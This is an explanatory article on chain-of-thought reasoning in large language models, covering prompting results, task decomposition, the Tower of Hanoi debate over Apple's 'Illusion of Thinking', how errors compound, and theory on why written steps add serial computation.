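# Chain-of-thought reasoning in large language models: how it works and what it does not give

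## What a chain of thought is

A chain of thought is the text a large language model writes between a question and its answer, working through the problem in steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) chose the name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* because the text imitates a person's step-by-step thinking and comes before the answer, whereas an explanation usually comes after. Users had to ask for this text in 2022, but by late 2026 the leading models write it without being asked, and on several of them nobody outside the company that made them can turn it off.

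### Tokens and forward passes

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one run of the network, called a forward pass, a fixed stack of layers processes the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. The program running the network then picks one token, either the most likely one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes.

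Every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, along with the user's question. Only the text changes from one pass to the next, while the network stays the same throughout the answer.

Each pass also has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of computation, so a model cannot do more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one before it has to produce output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) thought this was part of the reason why language models of the time could write simple programs but failed at long addition. However, a model can produce other text before the answer.

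### One problem, answered twice

A cafeteria has 23 apples. The cooks use 20 for lunch and buy 6 more. How many apples are there now?

Wei and colleagues used this problem to illustrate their method. When the prompt contained a solved example with only the final answer, the model immediately answered 27, which is wrong. When the same example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered 9.

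The two versions differ in the text available to the network when it must produce the answer. In the first version, it has only the question and the opening of a reply, which contain the numbers 23, 20 and 6. The 3 apples left after lunch appear nowhere, so the network has to do both the subtraction and the addition internally before it produces a number. In the second version, the text already contains "3 + 6 =" when the network produces the 9, so that pass has only one single-digit addition to do. By the time the model reaches "The answer is", the 9 is also in the text, and the last pass only has to copy it.

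Mistakes carry forward in the same way, because a written step is available to every later pass whether or not it is right. If the model had written that 23 − 20 = 4, the later passes would have had 4 to work from, and the answer would probably have been 10.

### From scratchpads to a single sentence

Before anyone called this a chain of thought, Nye and colleagues trained models to write out intermediate results in a space they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text showed 9 + 7, with the 6 written down and the 1 carried, then 2 + 5 + 1, and finally the answer, 86. The team trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, whose count is a rough measure of its size) on sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten. On these longer sums, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with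 one did better than smaller ones.

The method also worked on tasks other than addition. A model of 137 billion parameters, shown four examples of how to evaluate a polynomial, went from 8.8% correct to 20.1% when the examples included a scratchpad. After training, using a scratchpad raised its accuracy in predicting the output of short artificial Python programs from 20% to 41.5%. But the gain depended on having enough training data. When trained on only 374 programming problems written by people, the model got 5% right when it traced the program line by line and 10% when it predicted the result directly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the scratchpad as a working memory made of written tokens. The survey also notes that the scratchpad keeps earlier results available but does not check that each step follows from the one before.

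Wei and colleagues did this without the training. They wrote eight solved problems by hand, with the working included, and put them in front of each new question. For comparison, they used ordinary examples that gave only the answers. The largest model they tested was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, PaLM scored 17.9% with the ordinary examples and 56.9% with the worked ones. The previous best was 55%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that researchers had trained for the task and paired with a second model to check its answers. Models had little to gain on problems that take a single step, and GPT-3's score on these fell from 90.9% to 88.8%.

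Two further tests help explain why it worked. In one, the examples had a row of dots in place of the working, as long as the equation the problem called for. This gave the model extra tokens, and so extra passes, but no written working. In the other, the working came after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as no chain of thought. For these models, then, the steps had to have content and come before the answer, as the cafeteria example suggests. The test with dots is weaker general evidence than the other, since nobody had trained the models to use dots.

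In 2022, small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought, and most models under 10 billion parameters did worse with them than without them. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size a model needs to benefit has been falling as developers train models specifically to write chains of thought.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the worked examples could be replaced by the sentence "Let's think step by step", added after the question. A second prompt then gave the model the question, the added sentence and its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples still did better on GSM8K,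 at 48.7%.

The sentence did not help on common-sense questions. The score on one such test, CommonsenseQA, fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Kojima and colleagues noticed that many of the chains of thought were still logically sound, or contained only mistakes a person might make, so a chain of thought can look sensible without improving the score.

### One name for three things

"Chain of thought" now refers to a prompting technique, a behavior learned in training, and the reasoning text a model writes, and a claim about one may not hold for the others.

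Wei and Kojima and their colleagues studied the prompting technique, in which the user words the request so that an ordinary model writes out steps. The technique does not change the model.

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well) to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released one such model, o3, in April 2025, describing it as "trained to think for longer before responding" (OpenAI, 2025), and has since withdrawn it from ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Claude 4* announced two modes for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, one for near-instant replies and another, extended thinking, for harder problems. Newer models have surpassed both, and the leaders in late 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

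A thinking mode is a setting, like the one on Claude Opus 4, that lets the same model either write a chain of thought or answer immediately. Increasingly, the model makes this choice instead of the user. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic lets the model determine when to think and how much. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, lists several models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, that reject any request to turn thinking off.

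A model can still reason in writing when its reasoning mode is switched off. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) collected direct answers either by asking for the answer alone or by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off after 16 tokens, which is a few words. Many models ignored the request for the answer alone. Strictly told not to show any working, 29 openly available models still gave long answers about a third of the time on grade-school mathematics, though some of these answers only restated the question. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 79% of a set of competition problems. The team also sampled its long answers across benchmarks, and every one they sampled contained a step of reasoning.

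The measured benefit of a chain of thought therefore depends on which answers it is compared with. On those competition problems, Ariel and colleagues found that a chain of thought improved Qwen4-Max's score by 2.7 percentage points over the answers it gave on request, and by 16.0 points over forced answers. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answer. Some reports that strong models gain little may therefore have compared a chain of thought with answers that also included reasoning. The 16.0-point figure is imperfect too, because forcing an answer involves starting the model's reply and cutting it short, which can change how it answers.

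The chain of thought shown on the screen may not be what the model wrote. A developer who uses OpenAI's models pays for the tokens of the chain of thought but does not see them. In a sample reply in OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens are hidden reasoning. Users can see only a summary, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it showed most chains of thought in full and used a smaller model to condense the longest, about 5% of them. By late 2026 Anthropic returned only summaries, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, and on its newer models it returned no reasoning text unless the developer asked for it.

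So anyone who judges a model's reasoning from a chat window is probably reading a paraphrase. The full text may or may not state what determined the answer, which is the separate question of faithfulness.

### Good steps, in which sense?

In the cafeteria problem, a good step is a correct one, which arithmetic can verify. But a chain with faulty steps can still reach the right answer, and a mostly correct chain can end in a wrong one. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, another Google model, had reached the right answer, and found two that had done so by luck, through faulty steps. They also read 50 that ended in a wrong answer. In 46% of those, the reasoning was almost right, with only a minor flaw such as a calculation error or one missing step.

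Other standards are harder to apply. If the problem never said how many apples the cafeteria started with, a model could assume a number and subtract correctly, but the rational response would be to notice that the question has no answer. If someone asks how much pesticide on the apples would make the diners ill, correct multiplication makes the answer more dangerous. If there are nine apples for twelve hungry children, dividing them equally gives each child three quarters of an apple, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether one child has a better claim than the rest.

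Some early evidence suggests that models can have some of these abilities without others. In May 2025 IEEE Spectrum described a test by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI. In one of its stories a shopper picks up a sealed packet of chips whose contents have gone mouldy. The models were good at working out what such a person knows, but bad at predicting what the person would do and at judging whether the action was reasonable. Those models are old by now. Performance improved significantly when the prompt told the model to consider, in its chain of thought, what the character was aware of, though this meant that a person had to specify the steps that would help.

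A step in a chain of thought can be correct, rational, safe or ethical, and a model that meets one of these standards may not meet the others. Training and prompting have made models better at producing correct steps. It is unclear how far that improvement extends to the other three standards, and whether it amounts to anything like the judgement people use when they decide not to trust or act on a line of reasoning, even a tidy one.

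## Decomposition: dividing a problem into smaller ones

Decomposition means dividing a problem into smaller ones whose solutions combine to solve it. The cafeteria problem divides into a subtraction and an addition that uses the subtraction's result. A model can also write at length without dividing the problem. If it only restates the question and comments on the apples, it still has to do both calculations. Wei and colleagues tested an extreme case when they replaced the working with a row of dots, which added tokens without dividing the problem.

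Decomposing a problem requires finding parts that are easier than the whole and knowing how to put them together. Solving every part without a mistake is a different ability. Much of the argument since 2025 about whether models "really" reason comes from tests that measure both abilities at once.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers have used often, separates the two abilities unusually well. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

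The largest disk cannot move to the third peg until all the others are on the middle one. So the player moves the other n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. Moving n − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one fewer disk, so the same method can be repeated until there is only one disk to move. If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves: three to clear the two smaller disks, one for the largest, and three to move the smaller ones onto it. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

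The decomposition therefore takes only a sentence or two to state, but carrying it out can take a million steps. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi for this reason. Each extra disk doubles the length of the shortest solution, so small errors compound quickly. The paper covers nine puzzles and models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 Pro.

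### Early methods, 2022–2023

Before reasoning models existed, researchers got ordinary models to divide problems by wording the prompt to encourage it, or by writing a program that called the model. These methods are now mainly of historical interest, because reasoning models learn to do similar things in training.

In least-to-most prompting, the model first lists the smaller questions that a problem contains. It then answers them from the easiest up, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next question. For the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, it would first work out how to move two. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) and tested it on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a model must translate into a sequence of basic actions. On commands that required longer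 sequences than the examples in the prompt, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored 99.7%, against about 16% with an ordinary chain of thought. On the math word problems in GSM8K, the gain was under two percentage points. The researchers wrote the example decompositions by hand, and examples from one kind of problem did not usually help with another.

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines how often models answer the parts of a question correctly but fail to combine them. For example, a model may correctly answer when Justin Bieber was born (1994) and who won the Masters golf tournament in 1994, but not who won the Masters in the year Bieber was born. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it answers correctly on their own. For GPT-3 models answering directly,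 the gap was about 40% and did not shrink with model size, although larger models recalled more facts. It narrowed when the prompt led the model to write out and answer follow-up questions before giving its final answer.

In self-consistency, the model answers the whole question many times, with some randomness, rather than dividing it into smaller ones. A program then takes the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this method to raise PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method works because wrong chains of thought tend to lead to different answers.

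Tree of thoughts adds a search. The model proposes several next steps and rates how promising each one is, and a program keeps the best. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), Yao, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with the search. Here too, people had defined a step in advance, as one calculation that uses up two of the numbers.

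### How errors compound

Suppose a model makes each move in the Tower of Hanoi correctly 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of getting s moves right in a row is 0.999ˢ. The shortest solution for ten disks takes 1,023 moves, so the model would complete it without a mistake about 36% of the time.

Now suppose the model tries each move three times and a program takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle rises to about 99.7%.

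| Disks | Moves | One try per move | Majority of three tries per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 96.9% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 99.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0 | 91% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | practically 0 | 4% |

Voting at every move matters because, with twenty disks, the chance that a complete attempt contains no error is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. Self-consistency, which votes on complete answers, would almost certainly have no correct one to choose.

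These figures hold only if a model that gets a move wrong once is no more likely to get it wrong when it tries that move again. A model could still average 99.9% but make the same mistake six times in ten on one move, which can't be detected from the average error rate. The vote on that move will usually pick the mistake, and the chance of finishing ten disks falls from 99.7% to about 35%.

Real errors do cluster. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on seven kinds of task that could be made longer without requiring a different skill. Accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, mostly because one or two kinds of error became more common. On a task with 50 steps, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name. The team traced such errors to particular attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which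 earlier tokens affect the next one. When the researchers located every error themselves and switched off a responsible head at that point, the average score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. A version that had to detect the errors automatically gained 6.8 points. In many cases, then, the network had computed both the right token and the wrong one but produced the wrong one, so asking it again does not provide an independent check.

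The calculation also assumes that errors are never corrected. A person who notices a wrong step can go back and fix it, and reasoning models learn to do something similar during training.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known test of how models perform on longer problems is a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue checkers along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

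The team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers for each size of puzzle and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The models had to list the moves themselves, without running a program.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Close to that point they also started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left.

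Shojaee and colleagues then gave the models the recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The team had expected following a method to take much less computation than finding one, and concluded that the models have trouble executing logical steps. They got the same result on Checker Jumping, but that is weaker evidence because the algorithm in that prompt works by trying possible moves and backing out of dead ends, so the model still had to do nearly all of the searching.

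The compounding of small errors only partly explains the collapse. With ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100, which suggests an error rate of around 1% per move. At that rate, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle. It also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it had gotten through more than 100 moves with ten.

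*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes the failures more firmly to compounding errors. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labeled in random order so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted an accumulation of small random errors. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning had not failed. The good fit is consistent with that reading but cannot show why a given move went wrong. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding, which removes the random choice of tokens. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks, where ordinary sampling had got 18.2% right, so random token choice was not the main cause.

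The number of steps also doesn't predict which puzzle is harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not the River Crossing puzzle with three actors and their agents, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and that the models therefore saw few of them in training.

### Replies and reruns

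Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, argued that the experiments had measured something other than reasoning. One objection was that the longer solutions did not fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the 4,095 moves needed for twelve disks but not the 8,191 needed for thirteen. Some models had also stopped on their own, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

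Lawsen admits that most of the failures came before nine disks, far below this limit, and suggests that the models were cutting their answers short unnecessarily. That doesn't fit the failures very well, because shortening an answer doesn't explain an illegal move early in it. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks and pointed out that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255.

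The objection about River Crossing was much more damaging. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across under the rules, and Apple's team had marked models as failing these impossible puzzles. The team left them out of the revised paper and argued that performance had already mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle does have a solution.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, to write a program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. In a small number of trials, they did so with very high accuracy and in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the algorithm is well known and probably in the training data, so writing it down tests little. That may be true, but it would still mean that the models have the decomposition, whether they worked it out or remembered it, and that they could not reliably carry out the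 moves themselves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each configuration. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached, so no answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

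The results for River Crossing were very different. When the team used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the version on which the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat, which has very few valid solutions. So solution length alone cannot explain the Tower of Hanoi results, and the original River Crossing result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

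### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks. It used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small language model that is not a reasoning model. A program called the model separately for each move, giving it the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The model returned its move and the new position, and the program passed both to the next call.

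The program kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If p is the chance that a single try is right, and all the wrong tries agree, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). If p is 99.9% and k is three, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion moves, and the whole puzzle succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

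The formula works only if voting happens often enough. If each call had to produce many moves, correct calls would still agree with each other, but they would become rare. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

Errors might also not be independent, so the program discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies often came from confused reasoning. In one of them, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2. It found three legal moves when, under the rule, there should have been only one, and it repeated its reasoning until it reached the output limit.

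On most moves the votes agreed almost at once, but move 10,241 took 18 votes. In each of the sample wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this move, the model read one peg upside down and took its bottom disk, number 14, for the top one. It then put disk 13 on a peg where disk 2 was on top. The wrong answers described the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted them as separate answers and split their votes. The right answer won, but a calculation based on averages leaves out repeated errors like this one.

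Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition themselves. They fixed in advance what counted as a step, and they put the strategy in every prompt: if the last move did not involve disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. They did this to test execution separately from what they call insight, the ability to come up with a plan. They add that models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one. But gpt-4.1-mini never had to decide here whether these were the right steps, and a program kept track of everything else.

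The result also helps to explain why the models Apple tested gained nothing from being given an algorithm. To follow the recursive version, a model must remember which smaller puzzle it is solving and which larger puzzles are still unfinished. The rule in Meyerson's prompt requires only the last move and the current position, and the program supplied both at every step. The error rate per move then stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. A model that writes a thousand moves in one answer can confuse the current position with any of the earlier ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), reports that earlier information interferes with a model's recall of newer updates much more than it does with a person's.

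In a smaller experiment, the team also let the model choose how to split the problem. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler tasks, other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. This shows that a model can work out how to split a task that has a familiar method. The team acknowledges that it is still an open question whether a model can do this for a problem nobody has yet split into parts.

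### Longer chains in 2026

Studies from 2026 looked for the same decline in other kinds of reasoning, often with newer models. Most found it, though at very different lengths.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) measures accuracy on three kinds of task as the number of steps grows. On two of them, the best models, versions of Gemini and Claude, followed the compounding formula, with a success rate of 92% to 99% per step. Over 50 steps, a 99% rate gives a 61% chance of success, while a 92% rate gives less than 2%. On the third task, which involved chains of social relations, every model's accuracy collapsed after five steps, and even the best model's fell to 50% in fewer than five. A model's success rate per step evidently varies with the kind of task.

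Logic programs gave a similarly low figure. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), eight frontier models had to determine whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Beyond a depth of ten steps, their accuracy fell toward chance and they increasingly answered that the statement could not be proved, even though the problems were well within the length of text they can handle. When the researchers varied the depth and the amount of text separately, increasing either one did about the same harm. Most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers accept that a higher limit might have improved the results.

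*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) seems to point the other way. It tested sixteen open models on chains of the form "if A then B, if B then C", with up to 128 links. Most scored at or near 100% even at the longest length, and the few that scored lower were reasoning models, including one at 70%. However, the correct answer to every question was "True", so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "True". The seven models without reasoning training also had only 128 tokens of output, too few to write out 128 steps.

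The last part of the test suggests that they may have done this. Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted a link in the chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. The same seven models scored zero or almost zero, usually because they again answered "True". The reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The prompt included no instructions for handling a contradiction, and the scores might have been higher if it had. Even so, the near-perfect results on plain chains are weak evidence that length is harmless.

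In practical work, failures often come from a single early mistake. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software), describes a "no-recovery bottleneck". Once an agent has accepted a wrong intermediate result, it seldom detects the error and goes back, so the error affects every later step. The term comes from *LEAD* (2026), which prompts models to solve one small part of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, starting from an intermediate position.

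The same review cites a badly outdated finding by the evaluation group METR that models in early 2025 succeeded on fewer than 10% of tasks that take a skilled person more than about four hours. In November 2026, METR reported that public models complete half of the tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, on a set made up largely of software work. A task of that length involves many steps, and a model would be unlikely to finish it if any single mistake caused it to fail.

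Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's "collapse" result with the success of a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI, which solved an open research problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. That success is hard to reconcile with a general limit of ten steps, or even a thousand. It is easier to explain if much depends on whether the model can correct earlier steps before giving its answer.

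## Serial computation: why writing steps down helps

Computation is serial when each step needs the result of the step before. Baking a cake is similar, in that extra cooks don't help much because nobody can put it in the oven until someone has mixed it. A language model can do only a limited amount of serial computation before it has to produce a token. The main theoretical explanation for why a chain of thought helps is that writing steps down removes this limit.

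### What fits into one forward pass

Within a layer, the network processes all the tokens at the same time. The layers run one after another, so a network with 60 layers can do about 60 rounds of work, each depending on the last. A longer question increases the work in each round but not the number of rounds.

The network keeps its internal results and can reuse them when it works on later tokens. This doesn't add rounds, however, because layer 20 can read only what layer 19 produced for the earlier tokens. A chain of dependent results therefore moves up one layer at a time and ends at the last layer. When the model writes a result down as a token, that token enters the next pass at layer 1, so every layer is available for the next step.

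Computer scientists use a class of problems called TC0 to describe what a fixed number of rounds can achieve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), defines TC0 in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A gate can compute AND, OR or NOT, or output whether most of its inputs are 1, and it can have any number of inputs. A problem is in TC0 if circuits with some fixed number of layers can solve it at every size, though larger problems can use more gates, within limits. For example, adding two numbers is in TC0, however many digits they have.

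### Shuffling five cards

A standard example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0 is to follow five cards through a list of shuffles.

| Shuffle | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two cards | B A C D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the first three cards | A B E C D |
| Swap the third and fifth cards | A B D C E |

A model needs only the row above and the next shuffle to write each row. Five cards have only 120 possible orders, so each row is a small task, and later rows are no harder than earlier ones.

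A model that has to give the final order immediately must combine the shuffles internally. It doesn't have to take them one at a time, because any two neighboring shuffles are equivalent to a single shuffle. The network can merge the whole list in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 shuffles take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed. No known method handles five cards in a constant number of rounds. Such a method does exist for four or fewer, which is why theorists use five.

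Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested the idea by training transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models, on four tasks. One was modular addition, which is in TC0, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The others were finding the combined effect of several shuffles, squaring a number repeatedly, and computing a circuit's output from its gates. Transformers without a chain of thought needed a great many layers for these three tasks or could not learn them at all, while those with a chain of thought succeeded as soon as they had more than a few layers.

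### How much each amount of writing adds

The number of written steps matters too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many tokens it can write before answering a question of n tokens.

| Tokens written first | For a 1,000-token question | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
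| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Logarithmic in n | Around 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Linear in n | Around 1,000 | Five-card shuffles, and any other task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading |
| Polynomial in n (n², n³ and so on) | A million or more | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

With no written steps, a transformer can't reliably determine whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another, or solve systems of linear equations of arbitrary size. A logarithmic number of steps hardly changes this. Merrill and Sabharwal's original result allowed for a small gain, but Li and colleagues later showed that a transformer with so few steps still can't solve problems outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any reasoning problem that so few steps would help solve.

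A linear number of tokens clearly helps, because the model can write one row per shuffle. The street problem takes more, since the known method uses a quadratic number, or about a million tokens for a question of 1,000. A linear chain still can't solve problems that take a computer much more than n² steps, where n is the length of the question in tokens. With a polynomial number of tokens, the transformer can solve everything in the class P, the usual formal definition of what a computer can solve efficiently. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many passes would probably take too much computation to be practical.

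The proof for these larger classes shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. The transformer has nowhere to store the tape, so it uses these records to work out the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up the recorded movements to find that position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. The transformer can therefore simulate t steps of the machine by writing t tokens.

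These results depend on several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the numbers inside the network increase slowly with the length of the text. To show what a transformer can do, they also assume a slightly more general version of a standard normalization step and an idealized form of attention, in which each attention head gives equal weight to the tokens it selects and ignores the others. Their proofs of what a transformer can't do don't need either of these two assumptions. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, as on real hardware, and show that T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. But they let the size of the network's internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the input, and they allow a different network for each input length.

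The argument also assumes that TC0 is strictly smaller than P. Almost everyone in the field believes this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question in August 2026.

### What the theorems leave out

A theorem of this kind shows that a network with suitable weights exists, but not that training will find those weights. For example, long addition is in TC0, so in theory a transformer needs no written steps for it. Yet the models that Nye and colleagues trained without a scratchpad failed completely on sums longer than those in their training data, so something other than the TC0 limit must have stopped them.

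The formal limit is also far beyond what real models can do. If merging a list of shuffles in pairs took two layers per round, a network with 60 layers could do 30 rounds, enough for more than a billion shuffles. Real models start making mistakes after a few dependent steps, presumably because training doesn't produce such an efficient method. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theory to the behavior of trained models a central challenge for the field.

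The proofs also assume that every written token is correct. Real models make errors, which is why the models Apple tested could fail at the Tower of Hanoi with most of their token allowance unused. The theorems treat a question as a string of symbols with one correct answer, so they don't cover whether the question should be answered or whether a step toward the answer is safe.

### Facts that rarely appear together

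Another explanation is that writing steps down lets the model connect facts that rarely or never appear together in its training data. Suppose some web pages mention that a village lies in a certain valley, others mention that the valley is chalk, and many more explain that chalk makes water hard, but no page mentions both the village and hard water. If the model answers directly whether the village has hard water, it can draw on little except how common hard water is in general. If it first writes down the valley and then the chalk, each step connects two things that often appear together in the data.

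Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why Think Step by Step?*, trained a small language model on artificial data about variables that influence one another. Each training example showed only a few closely connected variables, a condition they call locality of experience. They then asked the model about pairs of variables that had never appeared together. Its estimates were better when it first generated values for the variables in between. When the training examples were not local, the intermediate steps gave no advantage. Prystawski and colleagues also proved that, for variables arranged in a chain, using the intermediate ones reduces the bias in the estimate.

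This explanation doesn't depend on the network's depth. A network with dozens of layers has more than enough depth to follow two or three links, so the explanation covers short problems that the theorems about TC0 don't. It also fits GPT-3's trouble with the question about Justin Bieber and the Masters.

Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, use a similar picture to work out how much the steps should help. They treat reasoning as a Markov chain, where each state depends only on the previous state and the rule for that step. The model has to infer the rules from solved examples in its prompt. A direct example shows only the start and the end, while an example with a chain of thought also shows every state in between.

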